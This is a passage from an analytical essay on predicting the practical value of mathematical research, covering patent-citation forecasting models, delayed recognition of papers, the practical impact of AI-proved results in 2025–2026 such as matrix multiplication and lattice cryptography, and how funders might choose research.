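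The held-back papers came from the same years as the training papers, so this did not test forecasting. To test it, Masclans and colleagues scored 5.2 million papers from 126 American universities with models trained only on earlier data. They divided the papers into four equal groups by score.

| Score | Papers cited by a renewed patent | Share of all such papers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.72% | 2% |
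| Second quarter | 3.50% | 12% |
| Third quarter | 9.84% | 33% |
| Highest quarter | 15.56% | 53% |

Papers in the highest quarter were more than twenty times as likely to be cited by a renewed patent as those in the lowest, but about 84 percent of the highest quarter had no such citation. Renewed patents also cited some papers in the lowest quarter. One was a 2012 paper from the California Institute of Technology on controlling a system whose parts communicate with a delay, a topic that grew out of the control theory Kálmán worked on.

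It is easy to read too much into a model's score because useful papers are rare. Only 4.93 percent of the papers available for training were useful in the sense of being linked to a renewed patent. Suppose a model flags 75 percent of the useful papers (its sensitivity) and leaves 75 percent of the others unflagged (its specificity), which is roughly how these models did. Of 10,000 papers, 493 would be useful, and the model would flag 370 of them along with 2,377 of the other 9,507. Only about 13 percent of the 2,747 flagged papers would then be useful. In the training sample, where half the papers were useful, the share would be 75 percent.

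A list on which 13 percent of the papers prove useful is still nearly three times as good as a random one. A company looking for ideas to license might be very happy with it, but a funder who rejected everything else would lose a quarter of the useful papers.

Masclans and colleagues also tested whether commercial language could raise the models' scores. They had ChatGPT rewrite 50,000 abstracts to sound more commercial without adding information. On average, the scores did not change significantly, and the rewritten abstracts were less likely to reach the top fifth. This is an advantage over human reviewers if such language sways them, though an applicant who knew how the model worked might find a more effective way to inflate the score.

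They then looked at one university's technology transfer office, which patents and licenses its researchers' inventions. Researchers had reported an invention connected with 25 percent of the papers in the highest-scoring quarter and 5 percent of those in the lowest. But among 1,305 inventions whose later progress they analysed, a higher score made no clear difference to the chance of earning any revenue. The models were better at predicting which papers somebody would try to commercialise than which attempts would earn revenue.

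### What the scores mean for mathematics

The scores run from 0 to 1. For each field, Masclans and colleagues estimated how much more likely a paper scoring 1 was to be cited by a renewed patent than a paper scoring 0. The difference was 27 percentage points in chemistry, 19 in biology and 7 in the mathematical sciences, where the estimate was based on 183,502 papers. Their analysis, which also allowed for the university and the year, accounted for 13.5 percent of the variation in biology and 3.5 percent in mathematics.

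The scores still have some predictive value in mathematics. On the fitted line, a mathematics paper with a score of 0.1 had about a 0.8 percent chance of being cited in this way, and one with a score of 0.9 had about a 6.4 percent chance, eight times as high. But few mathematics papers are cited in this way, which makes a model's flags less reliable. If 2 percent of a field's papers were cited this way, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity as before would be right about only 6 percent of the papers it flagged.

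In mathematics, high-scoring abstracts were more likely to contain "algorithms", "optimization", "Bayesian" and "regression", while low-scoring ones were more likely to contain "algebra", "conjecture", "invariant" and "symmetry". This suggests that the models learned to distinguish mathematics that is already close to an application from mathematics that isn't. A funder could make much of the same distinction by reading the title. SciBERT may also have processed the rest of the abstract poorly, because its developers trained it on papers from the life sciences and computer science.

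The models also count only papers that a patent cites directly, but mathematics papers with any link to a patent are typically five citation links away from one.

Masclans and colleagues say that their measure captures fairly immediate commercial use, not early-stage research that may take decades. Among papers that a renewed patent eventually cites, the first such citation comes after 3.5 years on average. This time limit affects the training data as well as the test, because the oldest papers used to train each model had 13 years to be put to use, and any that took longer were labelled useless.

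Suppose someone had used the same method in 1976, with papers from 1962 to 1971. Gallager's 1962 article on error-correcting codes would very probably have been labelled useless, since engineers ignored the codes until the 1990s. The model would have learned to give low scores to papers like it, and more data from the same period would not have fixed this.

### Papers noticed only after decades

Papers that wait decades for attention are known as "sleeping beauties". In 2015 Qing Ke and colleagues at Indiana University looked for them among 22 million papers from the natural and social sciences. They plotted each paper's citations per year and drew a straight line from its first year to its peak. For each year in between, they divided the gap between the line and the actual number of citations by that number (or by 1 if there were none). The sum of these ratios is the paper's "beauty coefficient".

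A paper whose citations rise steadily to their peak has a coefficient of 0. If a paper receives no citations until 50 years after publication, when it receives 100, the line rises by two a year and the coefficient is 2 + 4 + … + 98 = 2,450.

Ke and colleagues found that the coefficients ran continuously from ordinary papers to extreme cases, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers. Forecasters therefore cannot safely dismiss long delays as freak events. Many of the most delayed papers became important outside their own field, so the people who needed them may not have been reading the journals that published them.

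One of the most extreme cases is a mathematical paper from 1901, in which the statistician Karl Pearson showed how to find the line or plane that best fits a set of points. This is the basis of principal component analysis, which reduces many measurements to a few. Ke and colleagues dated the sharp rise in the paper's citations to 2002.

Harold Hotelling worked out the method independently in 1933, and psychologists were using it to analyse test scores long before most of them would have cited Pearson, so it did not wait a century for a use. A late rise in citations may show only that people have started to credit the original source. Citation delays are therefore a rough guide to delays in use, and Ke and colleagues did not measure practical value.

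### Language models as forecasters

General-purpose language models are trained on far more mathematics and engineering than any reviewer has read, which might help them match mathematical results with practical problems. So far, researchers have mostly tested whether such models can predict a paper's influence on other researchers.

In *FAME*, Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that leading language models could not reliably tell high-impact new papers from ordinary ones. Their own system, which tracks how research topics develop over time, did consistently better on 3,200 papers from three fast-moving subfields. The language models also improved when they received information about these trends. A paper's text may not contain enough information to predict its impact, because that impact depends partly on what other researchers are about to work on.

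*LLM4Impact* (2026) describes a model that predicts a paper's citations in each of its first five years, using the text and information about the paper's authors, institution, journal, references and related papers. On one set of test papers, its typical error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was about a third larger for the fifth year than for the first. Five years is a short time in mathematics. Some of the model's success may come from information about who wrote the paper, which would not help in choosing between two theorems by the same person.

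Even a perfect forecast of a paper's citations would only weakly predict its practical use. At the university that Masclans and colleagues studied in detail, the correlation between a paper's academic citations and whether any patent cited it was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Longer forecasts are much harder to test because the training data of today's models already includes what happened. If someone asked a model to judge Euler's theorem as a reader in 1763 might have, it would already have been trained on text about RSA. Telling it to disregard RSA would not solve the problem, just as similar instructions did not for the people in Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight. A fairer test would be to train a model only on text from before, say, 1950, have it rank several thousand theorems of the time, and compare the ranking with what people later used. Nobody would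 have to wait until 2100 for the answers, but someone would still have to find out which theorems people had used, including those that no patent or paper cited.

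## What practical use have the AI-proved results of 2025 and 2026 had?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all produced by an unreleased AI model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a result. The model solved 63 percent of the 372 completely and proved special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Even at the higher price, the successful attempts would have cost less than $400,000 in total.

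This was the largest release of the year. In May OpenAI had published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946 (The Decoder, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*). In August OpenAI solved ten more problems for less than $2,000 each (Willison, 2026, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal models. djbinder (2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

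That list ranks problems by how often papers mention them, which measures mathematicians' interest, not practical value. As of early December, nobody seems to have reported a practical use for any of the 372 results.

### Why an immediate use was unlikely

Three days after the October release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results. But he had "no doubt" that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do new things with them, some of which would have practical value. This forecast has no date, and with so many papers it could hardly turn out wrong. But it does allow for indirect uses of the kind Lipton expects from galactic algorithms.

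The lack of uses after two months is very weak evidence that the results will never be used. Suppose 5 percent of the 372 results will eventually be used, with delays spread evenly over 25 years. About 19 results would then be used, but the expected number in the first two months would be only 0.12.

People may also need years to understand the proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz has worked for many years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the 372 problems. She found OpenAI's proof impossible to read without AI help.

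Some of the theorems would have changed little even if engineers had understood them at once, because people already believed them. The Unique Games Conjecture, for example, implies limits on how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to many optimisation problems. One is dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 percent of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more (assuming, as nearly everyone does, that P and NP are different). Theorists can now stop looking for a better guarantee, but many had already stopped. Engineers with real networks usually run a method with no strong guarantee and check whether the answer is good enough.

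The October release also included a proof that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly primes are spaced, all have real part at most 7/8. Leech and colleagues rate its practicality as "none". The proof also covers related functions, so some algorithms that used random choices no longer need them, but the random versions are already fast. For example, a program that used the Miller–Rabin test without randomness to check whether n is prime would have to run a round of the test with every number up to 2(ln n)², even under the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which is stronger than the October theorem. For a number with 1,024 binary digits, that is about a million rounds, compared with 40 for the random version.

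### What the new running times would save

Faster algorithms look more promising, because we can calculate how many steps they would save. The savings below assume that the old and new methods have equal constant factors, which favors the new ones.

| Problem | Earlier growth | New growth | Input size | Saving with equal constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | 1 billion numbers | 1.6% |
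| All-pairs shortest paths | n³ | n^2.9995 | 1 million places | 0.7% |
| Fourier transform (October) | n log n | n(log n)^0.9999999999999 | 1 billion points | 1 part in 3 trillion |
| Fourier transform (November) | n log n | about n√(log n) | 1 billion points | 5.5 times fewer steps |
| Matrix multiplication | n^2.807 (Strassen) | n^2.25 | 10,000 rows | 170 times fewer steps |

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero, such as −7, 2 and 5. The usual method sorts the list and, for each number, searches for two others that complete the sum by moving inwards from both ends. This takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, having simplified and strengthened a proof by an internal Anthropic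 model. For a billion numbers, n² steps would take about 32 years at a billion steps a second, and the new exponent would shorten that by about six months.

Comparing the new algorithm with n² also overstates its advantage, because earlier methods already save a factor of roughly (log n)². For a billion numbers, that factor is about 900 in theory. If the constants were equal, the new algorithm would save more than the earlier methods only when n had more than 11,000 digits.

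The theoretical effect is larger. Computer scientists had used the assumed difficulty of 3SUM as evidence that many other problems need about n² steps, such as checking whether any three of n points lie on a line. That evidence is now weaker, so a programmer has slightly more reason to look for faster methods for these problems. But the new 3SUM algorithm does not itself provide one, and reducing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would have no practical value.

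OpenAI's October result on the Fourier transform was even less useful in practice. To save 1 percent, a signal would need so many points that writing down how many digits that number has would take about 43 billion digits. On 24 November, OpenAI reduced the growth in the number of operations to roughly N√(log N) and proved that no other method that only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants can do fundamentally better, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*.

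A forecaster who had dismissed the October result because of its exponent would therefore have had to redo the calculation seven weeks later. For a signal of a million points, the new bound is 4.5 times smaller than the old one, so the new method could be faster if its constant were less than 4.5 times that of the fast Fourier transform, which is a demanding condition. The exact exponent of the logarithm is ½ plus a term that shrinks to zero as the signal gets longer, and for a million points this term could still be large. If it were 0.3, the saving would drop from 4.5 times to 1.8 times. The potential gain also grows so slowly that a tenfold saving would require a signal of 2¹⁰⁰ points, which no instrument could record. Engineers have also spent sixty years fitting the existing method to their chips, where moving the data often takes longer than the arithmetic.

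### How large is the constant for matrix multiplication?

Matrix multiplication is the one case where the improvement in the exponent is big enough to matter at ordinary sizes. Earlier progress had been slow. Before OpenAI's work, the last record that Pass lists lowered the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177, which would save about 0.15 percent of the steps for matrices with 10,000 rows. At that size, the new exponent of 9/4 would reduce the roughly 170 billion steps of Strassen's method to one billion if the constants were equal. The new method's constant is larger, and how much larger determines the size at which it overtakes Strassen's.

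| New constant, compared with Strassen's | New method takes fewer steps above |
|---|---|
| 170 times larger | 10,000 rows |
| 1,000 times larger | 240,000 rows |
| 1 million times larger | 58 billion rows |

Storing one matrix with 58 billion rows and columns, at eight bytes per entry, would take about 27 billion terabytes.

OpenAI's first proof gave no constant because it bounded the exponent without giving an algorithm (Xie, 2026, *What the Machine Invented*). Pass's explicit algorithm starts with polynomials, and a small case shows where the saving comes from.

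1. Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂, P₃ and P₄, where all five have two coefficients.
2. Multiply A by the three differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and P₃ − zP₄ instead.
3. Multiply the second result by z and the third by z², and add all three. The middle terms cancel, leaving AP₁ − z³AP₄.
4. AP₁ contains only powers below z³, and z³AP₄ contains only z³ and higher powers, so we can read off both AP₁ and AP₄. The differences then give AP₂ and AP₃.

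Three multiplications have produced four products, but this is not yet a real gain, because each difference has three coefficients instead of two. With six polynomials and five differences, however, the remaining terms have a gap of two places between them. Pass follows OpenAI in using this gap to compute part of a seventh product. The algorithm builds up this small gain by repeating the trick in many variables, and then turns the polynomials into matrices.

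This repetition makes the constant huge. Pass's formula, where c is the number of multiplications in the basic trick, gives a limit of 2.56 for the exponent when c = 4, 2.37 when c = 10, and 2.26 when c = 100. The method approaches each limit only as the number of variables grows. Even with c = 10 and just 20 variables, one step handles matrices with more than 10²⁰ columns. Pass does not calculate the constant, but it is clearly too large for any computer.

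*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) suggests that smaller cases won't help much. It gives a formula for the exponent the approach achieves with a given number of polynomial coefficients. Two coefficients give less than 2.74 and three give less than 2.65, both better than Strassen's exponent. But matching the earlier record of 2.371 takes about 190 coefficients, and 1,000 still give only about 2.34. These exponents also describe how the number of operations grows for very large matrices, and don't provide a method that is faster at 10,000 rows.

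Someone may find a much simpler algorithm with a similar exponent, as has happened with other methods. The lower bound limits how few multiplications such an algorithm could use. According to Maier, OpenAI proved that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2, not counting additions. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is 500 million, so no algorithm can use fewer than about 1/340 of the multiplications in Strassen's method. Maier also mentions an older lower bound of about 2.5n², due to Markus Bläser. The older bound is stronger for matrices with fewer than about 625 rows.

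Engineers can conclude that no exact method for arbitrary matrices will make the number of operations grow almost as slowly as the size of the matrices. They can still save time in ways the theorem doesn't cover. Many matrices consist mostly of zeros, which a program can skip. Chips for AI often use numbers with only 8 or even 4 binary digits, which makes each multiplication faster but doesn't reduce the number of multiplications. Data centres can already use these methods, and can gain more from them than from a lower exponent.

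### AlphaEvolve's gains came from measured costs

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has saved Google a good deal of computing. It starts with a working program and a way to score it. A language model proposes changes, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the system uses the best versions as starting points for further changes.

AlphaEvolve found a short rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres so that less capacity is wasted. For example, if a computer has two idle processors but no free memory, the processors go to waste because nearly every job needs some memory. Novikov and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources, which is a large amount of computing at Google's scale. Google had been using the rule for over a year when it announced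 AlphaEvolve.

AlphaEvolve also worked on matrix multiplication in two different ways. First, it found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Using Strassen's method twice takes 49. A program that applied the new scheme repeatedly to matrices with 10,000 rows would use about 13 percent fewer multiplications than one that used Strassen's method. Mathematicians were impressed because nobody had improved on Strassen's count for this case in 56 years.

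In the second, AlphaEvolve looked for better ways to divide large matrices into pieces that fit a chip's fast memory. This leaves the number of multiplications unchanged and is the less interesting of the two results, but it is the one that saved Google time. It made an important part of the software for training Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster on average, which cut total training time by 1 percent. That part must therefore have taken about a twentieth of the total time.

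The score probably explains much of the difference. For the data centres it was wasted capacity, and for the Gemini software it was running time on the chip. Any improvement in the score was therefore a practical gain, and Google owned the machines to use it on. For the 4 × 4 matrices the score was the number of multiplications, which is only loosely related to running time. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) cites an August 2026 paper in which Matej Balog, one of AlphaEvolve's developers, also used AlphaEvolve to improve the general exponent. That exponent only matters for matrices too big to build, so before-and-after measurements are useless for it.

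This approach works only when someone already knows the problem and can measure success. Nobody in 1763 could have scored Euler's theorem for its value to public-key encryption. Also, AlphaEvolve's best practical results are computer programs fitted to one company's equipment, so they may be less useful elsewhere than a theorem, which holds everywhere.

### New results on lattice cryptography

The AI-proved results most immediately relevant to practice are about lattice cryptography, which engineers are adopting because a large quantum computer could break RSA. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on the subject by an internal Claude model. One describes a new attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems.

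A simple version of the underlying problem uses equations with small errors. Let x = 3 and y = 5 be secret numbers, and keep only remainders on division by 17. Then 2x + 7y is 41, which leaves 7, and adding an error of 1 gives 8. The sum 4x + y is 17, which leaves 0, and adding an error of −1 gives 16. Anyone could find x and y from two exact equations, but the errors make the answer uncertain. A real system has hundreds of unknowns, and no published method can find them quickly enough to threaten the system. The problem is equivalent to finding the point of a lattice, a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions, that is nearest to a given point.

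Most practical systems save space by using structured lattices, in which one row of numbers determines many others. In ML-KEM, the US standard for exchanging keys, a middle-size public key takes 1,184 bytes. FrodoKEM, which lacks this structure, needs 15,632 bytes for a similar level of security. Cryptographers have worried for years that the structure might also help an attacker.

The new attack is for quantum computers and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which lies between polynomial and exponential time. For a problem of size n = 1,024, a polynomial such as n³ gives about a billion steps, a quasi-polynomial such as n^(log₂ n) gives about 10³⁰, and the exponential 2ⁿ gives a number with more than 300 digits. These figures are not estimates of the attack's running time, but they show why cryptographers take a quasi-polynomial algorithm seriously even when nobody could run it on a system of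 realistic size.

In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standard for lattice-based signatures. But the panel expects the attack to improve, and it advised organisations to continue moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Experts could evaluate the practical effects of this new mathematics within days, a process that normally takes years, because the users, the systems and the relevant specialists already existed.

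A mathematical result can change a decision about security even if it doesn't break an encryption system. Suppose a bank would lose $1 billion if someone decrypted its archive, and a second, unrelated layer of encryption would remove this risk for $50 million. If the bank puts the chance of the loss at 2 percent, the expected loss is $20 million and the second layer isn't worth buying. If a new theorem raises that estimate to 10 percent, the expected loss is $100 million and the bank should buy the second layer. Timing matters too, because an eavesdropper can store messages today and decrypt them in twenty years. Theorems that support a system's security can also be useful, by saving a bank from buying protection it doesn't need.

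Visible decisions changed little after the attack. The panel told organisations to carry on with what they were already doing, and NIST kept its standards. In March 2025, before the attack appeared, NIST had chosen HQC, a system based on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM in case lattices turned out to be weak. The attack makes that backup more valuable.

Other, unpublished findings about cryptography now in use seem to have had a larger effect. The Record reported in December 2026 that they had led US officials to urge a faster switch to the new systems, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency said that these findings were separate from the lattice work. Aaronson had written on 25 November that he was "virtually certain" AI companies were holding back important results in this area, and that some algorithms found by AI would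 break systems in use. We can't yet judge how much mathematics the unpublished findings contain. If they are as serious as the officials' reaction suggests, AI-proved mathematics has had its first large practical effect in cryptography, and much of that effect is the cost of replacing systems that used to work.

### Is recognising uses now the harder part?

If AI makes theorems easier to prove, mathematicians and engineers might spend more time working out what the theorems are good for. There is some evidence of a similar change in science as a whole. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that the bottleneck moves to later stages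 of research, such as testing and checking.

This applies to mathematics only by analogy. A chemist has to test a new hypothesis by experiment, while a computer can check many proofs. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42 percent came with a complete computer-checked proof. Faster proofs don't shorten the later stages, which in mathematics are understanding a result and finding a use for it. If a theorem took ten years to prove and another 25 to reach a use, an instant proof would reduce the total from 35 years to 25.

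AI models are already good at connecting distant parts of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart". Xie examined 38 of the 372 problems and found that the model often applied an established method in a new setting. In one proof, for example, it used a 1983 theorem about maps without fixed points to settle a question about infinite groups.

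Models can also find answers that people have forgotten. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website listing the problems, pointed out that the model had instead found published solutions he hadn't known about. This sort of search could help an engineer who needs a theorem that somebody has already proved in an unfamiliar field.

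The results themselves can go unrecognised even when thousands of people are interested in them. The proof in OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication included, as a step, a new lower bound on the size of circuits that check whether all the items in a list are different, which answered a question from the 1970s. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI noticed this and that two outside mathematicians spotted it after publication. If experts can overlook an important theorem in their own subject, they will probably also overlook many practical uses in other fields.

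People have started to search the new proofs for reusable ideas. Xie used an AI system to read each of the 38 solutions and pick out up to three ideas that might work elsewhere. A lemma about circuits with three layers then led to a theorem about circuits with any fixed number of layers, so an idea was reused, but for another theorem in the same field.

There is much less evidence that AI can match known theorems to practical problems. The clearest examples are in cryptography, where the practical problem is already a mathematical one. According to Willison, before the lattice papers Anthropic had spent $100,000 running a model to look for weaknesses in cryptographic systems, with prompts requesting "genuinely hard findings". The company chose the target, so the model did not have to work out that its mathematics was relevant to security. Engineers in other fields often can't state their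 problem so precisely, or don't know that it has a mathematical part.

A broad search would be difficult even with a very good model, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 100 of the 100 million pairs of results and problems in the earlier example are useful matches. At one cent per pair, a model could examine all the pairs for $1 million. If it recognised 99 percent of the useful pairs and wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of the others, it would produce 99 good suggestions and about 100,000 bad ones. Having an engineer check each suggestion for $500 would cost about $50 million, or roughly $500,000 per useful match.

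That could still be a bargain, since a single match might be worth far more, but nearly all the money would go on checking suggestions rather than finding them. Checking would be much cheaper if a computer could do it, as when AlphaEvolve tests a scheduling rule on data from real computers. To check a use for a theorem about knots, somebody would first have to find a biologist with a suitable enzyme and an available laboratory.

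## How should research be chosen when its use is hard to foresee?

Funders must choose what to pay for long before anyone can check whether a result has a use. One traditional approach is to fund curious people and leave them alone.

### Does use follow curiosity?

Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study, defended this answer in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939). He describes asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful worker in science. Eastman chose the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi. Flexner replied that Marconi was "inevitable" and that the credit belonged to Maxwell, for his equations of electromagnetism, and to Heinrich Hertz, who detected radio waves in 1887 and 1888. According to Flexner, neither man had thought about the use of his work. His mathematical examples include non-Euclidean geometry, which he considered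 essential to relativity, and the group theory that physicists use to analyse the light from atoms.

Maxwell is a doubtful example, because in the 1860s he served on a committee that set a standard unit of electrical resistance, which telegraph engineers badly needed. Flexner also never asked whether someone else would have made Hertz's discovery. Oliver Lodge was measuring electric waves along wires in 1888, so radio might have arrived only slightly later without Hertz.

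Flexner accepted that free inquiry would waste "some precious dollars" and support some "harmless cranks", but thought that the benefits of bacteriology made all the waste in developing it look trivial. If a few results account for most of the value, one great success could outweigh the cost of thousands of failures. But bacteriology succeeded, and a fair account would include the money spent on fields that never produced anything useful. Flexner might not have minded, because he thought the satisfaction of understanding something was enough to justify research.

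Six years later Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, made a similar argument to the US president in *Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945). He called basic research "scientific capital" and thought it statistically certain that some fraction would lead to highly useful discoveries, although nobody could accurately predict the results of a particular project. He suggested the government spend about $10 million at first, rising to perhaps $50 million a year. But "some fraction" could mean one project in ten or one in 100,000, which would justify very different budgets.

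Bush also warned that a nation that relied on others for basic science would make slow industrial progress. The political scientist Donald Stokes objects in *Completing the Bush Model* that American industry had made its greatest advances using European science, as Bush's own report acknowledged, and that Japan later did much the same with Western science. OpenMind's *Radical Innovations* points out that Britain, by contrast, long won more Nobel Prizes per head than the United States but failed to stay competitive in British inventions such as the CT scanner. Mathematics is particularly easy to borrow because anyone can copy a published theorem, but a country still needs people who can understand it.

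### Why companies pay for too little

Economists have a different argument for public funding, which would hold even if curiosity were no better a guide than any other. In 1959 Richard Nelson argued that basic research often has practical value in many fields, so a company that pays for it captures only part of the benefit. Suppose a theorem would cost $1 million to prove and would save each of 100 companies $50,000. It would be worth $5 million in total, but no single company would pay for it.

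The company could try to sell the theorem to the others, but a buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, and a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay (Arrow, 1962, *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*). Patents solve this problem for some inventions but do much less for theorems. Even when an owner can charge, the price keeps some people from using an idea that would cost almost nothing to share. Arrow expected companies to underfund basic research most of all, because its main use is in other people's research, where its value is especially hard to estimate.

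The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for public support of research and development* (1998) adds that inventors combine ideas, so each new idea may be worth more as the stock of ideas grows. An eleventh idea can be paired with ten others, and a thousandth with 999. The extra pairs are valuable only if somebody can find the few good ones among the worthless ones.

The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) notes serious theoretical objections to public support but concludes that markets would still put too little into research without it. This argument is especially strong for mathematics, because theorems are easy to share and hard to own. But it applies equally to number theory and to the study of cracks in concrete, so it can't help a funder choose between them or decide how much to spend. Arrow's formal answer to the budget question was to spend until an extra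 dollar on research brings the same benefit as an extra dollar elsewhere. He admitted this was very hard to calculate, and thought governments could probably do no better than to adjust their spending according to past returns. In mathematics, a single result might determine whether those returns looked good.

### Seeking understanding and use together

Bush wrote that scientists do basic research "without thought of practical ends". Stokes thought this wrongly treated understanding and use as competing goals. In his 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant*, he classified research by whether it aims at understanding and, separately, whether it aims at use.

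| | Not aimed at use | Aimed at use |
|---|---|---|
| **Aimed at basic understanding** | Niels Bohr on the structure of the atom | Louis Pasteur on microbes |
| **Not aimed at basic understanding** | No name given | Thomas Edison on electric lighting |

Pasteur wanted both to gain a fundamental understanding of disease and fermentation and to save silkworms, wine and people with rabies. Shannon's information theory, the Kalman filter and compressed sensing also came from research with both theoretical and practical aims. Euler's theorem on remainders, like Bohr's work on the atom, came from research aimed only at understanding.

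Nelson came to agree with Stokes. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he admits that his 1959 paper treated basic research as largely unrelated to practical problems. Studying the history of the transistor changed his mind. He also cites two surveys in which industrial research managers named the academic fields that had helped them most, mostly fields like Pasteur's.

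Like Hindsight and TRACES, the surveys started from successes, so they don't show that such fields are more useful per project. Nelson himself thinks most modern research is in these fields. Stokes therefore gives funders a good reason not to assume that useful work is shallow, but a weaker reason to stop paying for work done with no use in mind.

### Spreading the money

OpenMind objects to all these arguments that knowing research often brings unexpected benefits is little help in deciding how much a government should spend or how it should divide the money among fields. If nobody can foresee what will be useful, the same argument could be used to defend every proposal that funders have rejected.

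One approach is to fund a varied portfolio of projects, as investors do. If 20 projects each have an independent 5 percent chance of proving useful, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent. If they all depend on the same future machine and succeed or fail together, that chance is only 5 percent. The expected number of successes is one in both cases. Variety makes the outcome more predictable but doesn't raise the average, and a government that funds thousands of projects has little reason to pay extra for predictability.

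Arrow gave a better reason for variety, which is that funders can learn as they go. He suggested starting with many different studies and gradually dropping the less promising ones. Suppose a funder has $200 million, each project costs $10 million to complete, and 5 percent of projects would succeed. If the funder completes 20 projects chosen at random, it can expect one success. It could instead spend the first $1 million on each of 100 projects and then complete the 11 that look best. About five of the 100 should be projects that would succeed. If early results put three of those among the final 11, the funder gets three successes for the same money. If early results don't help predict success, it can expect only about half a success, which is worse than choosing 20 at random at the start.

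This is a problem for mathematics, because early results are often a poor guide to practical use. A funder following Arrow's advice would probably have dropped Gallager's codes by 1970. But a theorem can still be used after its funding ends. Gallager's article remained available, although others had to rediscover what was in it.

In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, the economist Charles Hitch describes what can happen when a funder chooses too early. Before the Second World War, American aircraft companies built prototypes at their own expense, and the Army Air Corps flew them before choosing one. By the early 1960s the Air Force usually chose from drawings, and Hitch thought it tended to favour the more optimistic companies. Rival prototypes had become extremely expensive by then. Mathematical research is cheap by comparison, so funders can more easily support several approaches and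 judge them later.

### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't tell which good proposals will do best, a funder might reject the bad ones and draw lots for the rest. Suppose 200 good proposals compete for 100 grants, and ten of them would lead to something useful. A lottery would fund five of the ten on average. Reviewers about as accurate as the NIH panels would fund about 5.5, assuming scores follow a bell curve. A lottery with ten more grants would match that, so detailed ranking is worthwhile only if it costs less than ten grants.

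Several funders have used lotteries to award grants. Since 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one for its Explorer Grants, which support unusual ideas. Assessors first check that each proposal is workable and could change its field. Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants and reported in 2020 that 63 percent accepted the lottery for these grants, but only 40 percent supported one for other grants. Most applicants said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, although supporters had hoped it would save time. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when its panels cannot choose between proposals. The British Academy began using a lottery for small grants in 2022 and reported that the money then went to a wider range of researchers and universities.

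These results are about fairness and workload. Nobody has shown that research funded by lottery is either more useful or less useful than other research, and for mathematics it could take decades to find out. A lottery does reduce the incentive to exaggerate for applicants whose proposals are clearly good enough to enter, because bigger promises won't improve their chances, but applicants who are unsure of meeting the standard can still gain from exaggerating.

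### Prove it now, or wait?

All these methods choose among projects that somebody wants to do now. Another option is to leave a theorem unproved until somebody needs it. Rowlett warns that if mathematicians stop following their curiosity, we won't have the right mathematics when a problem arises. Christiano thought mathematicians could mostly wait for the problem. A rough calculation shows where they disagree.

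Suppose that proving a theorem today would cost C, and that with probability p somebody will eventually need it. If nobody has proved it by then, they will have to pay L to prove it, and they will lose a benefit of B a year during the T years this takes. The expected cost of waiting is therefore p(BT + L), and it makes sense to prove the theorem now if

p(BT + L) > C.

The figures below are invented, purely as an illustration.

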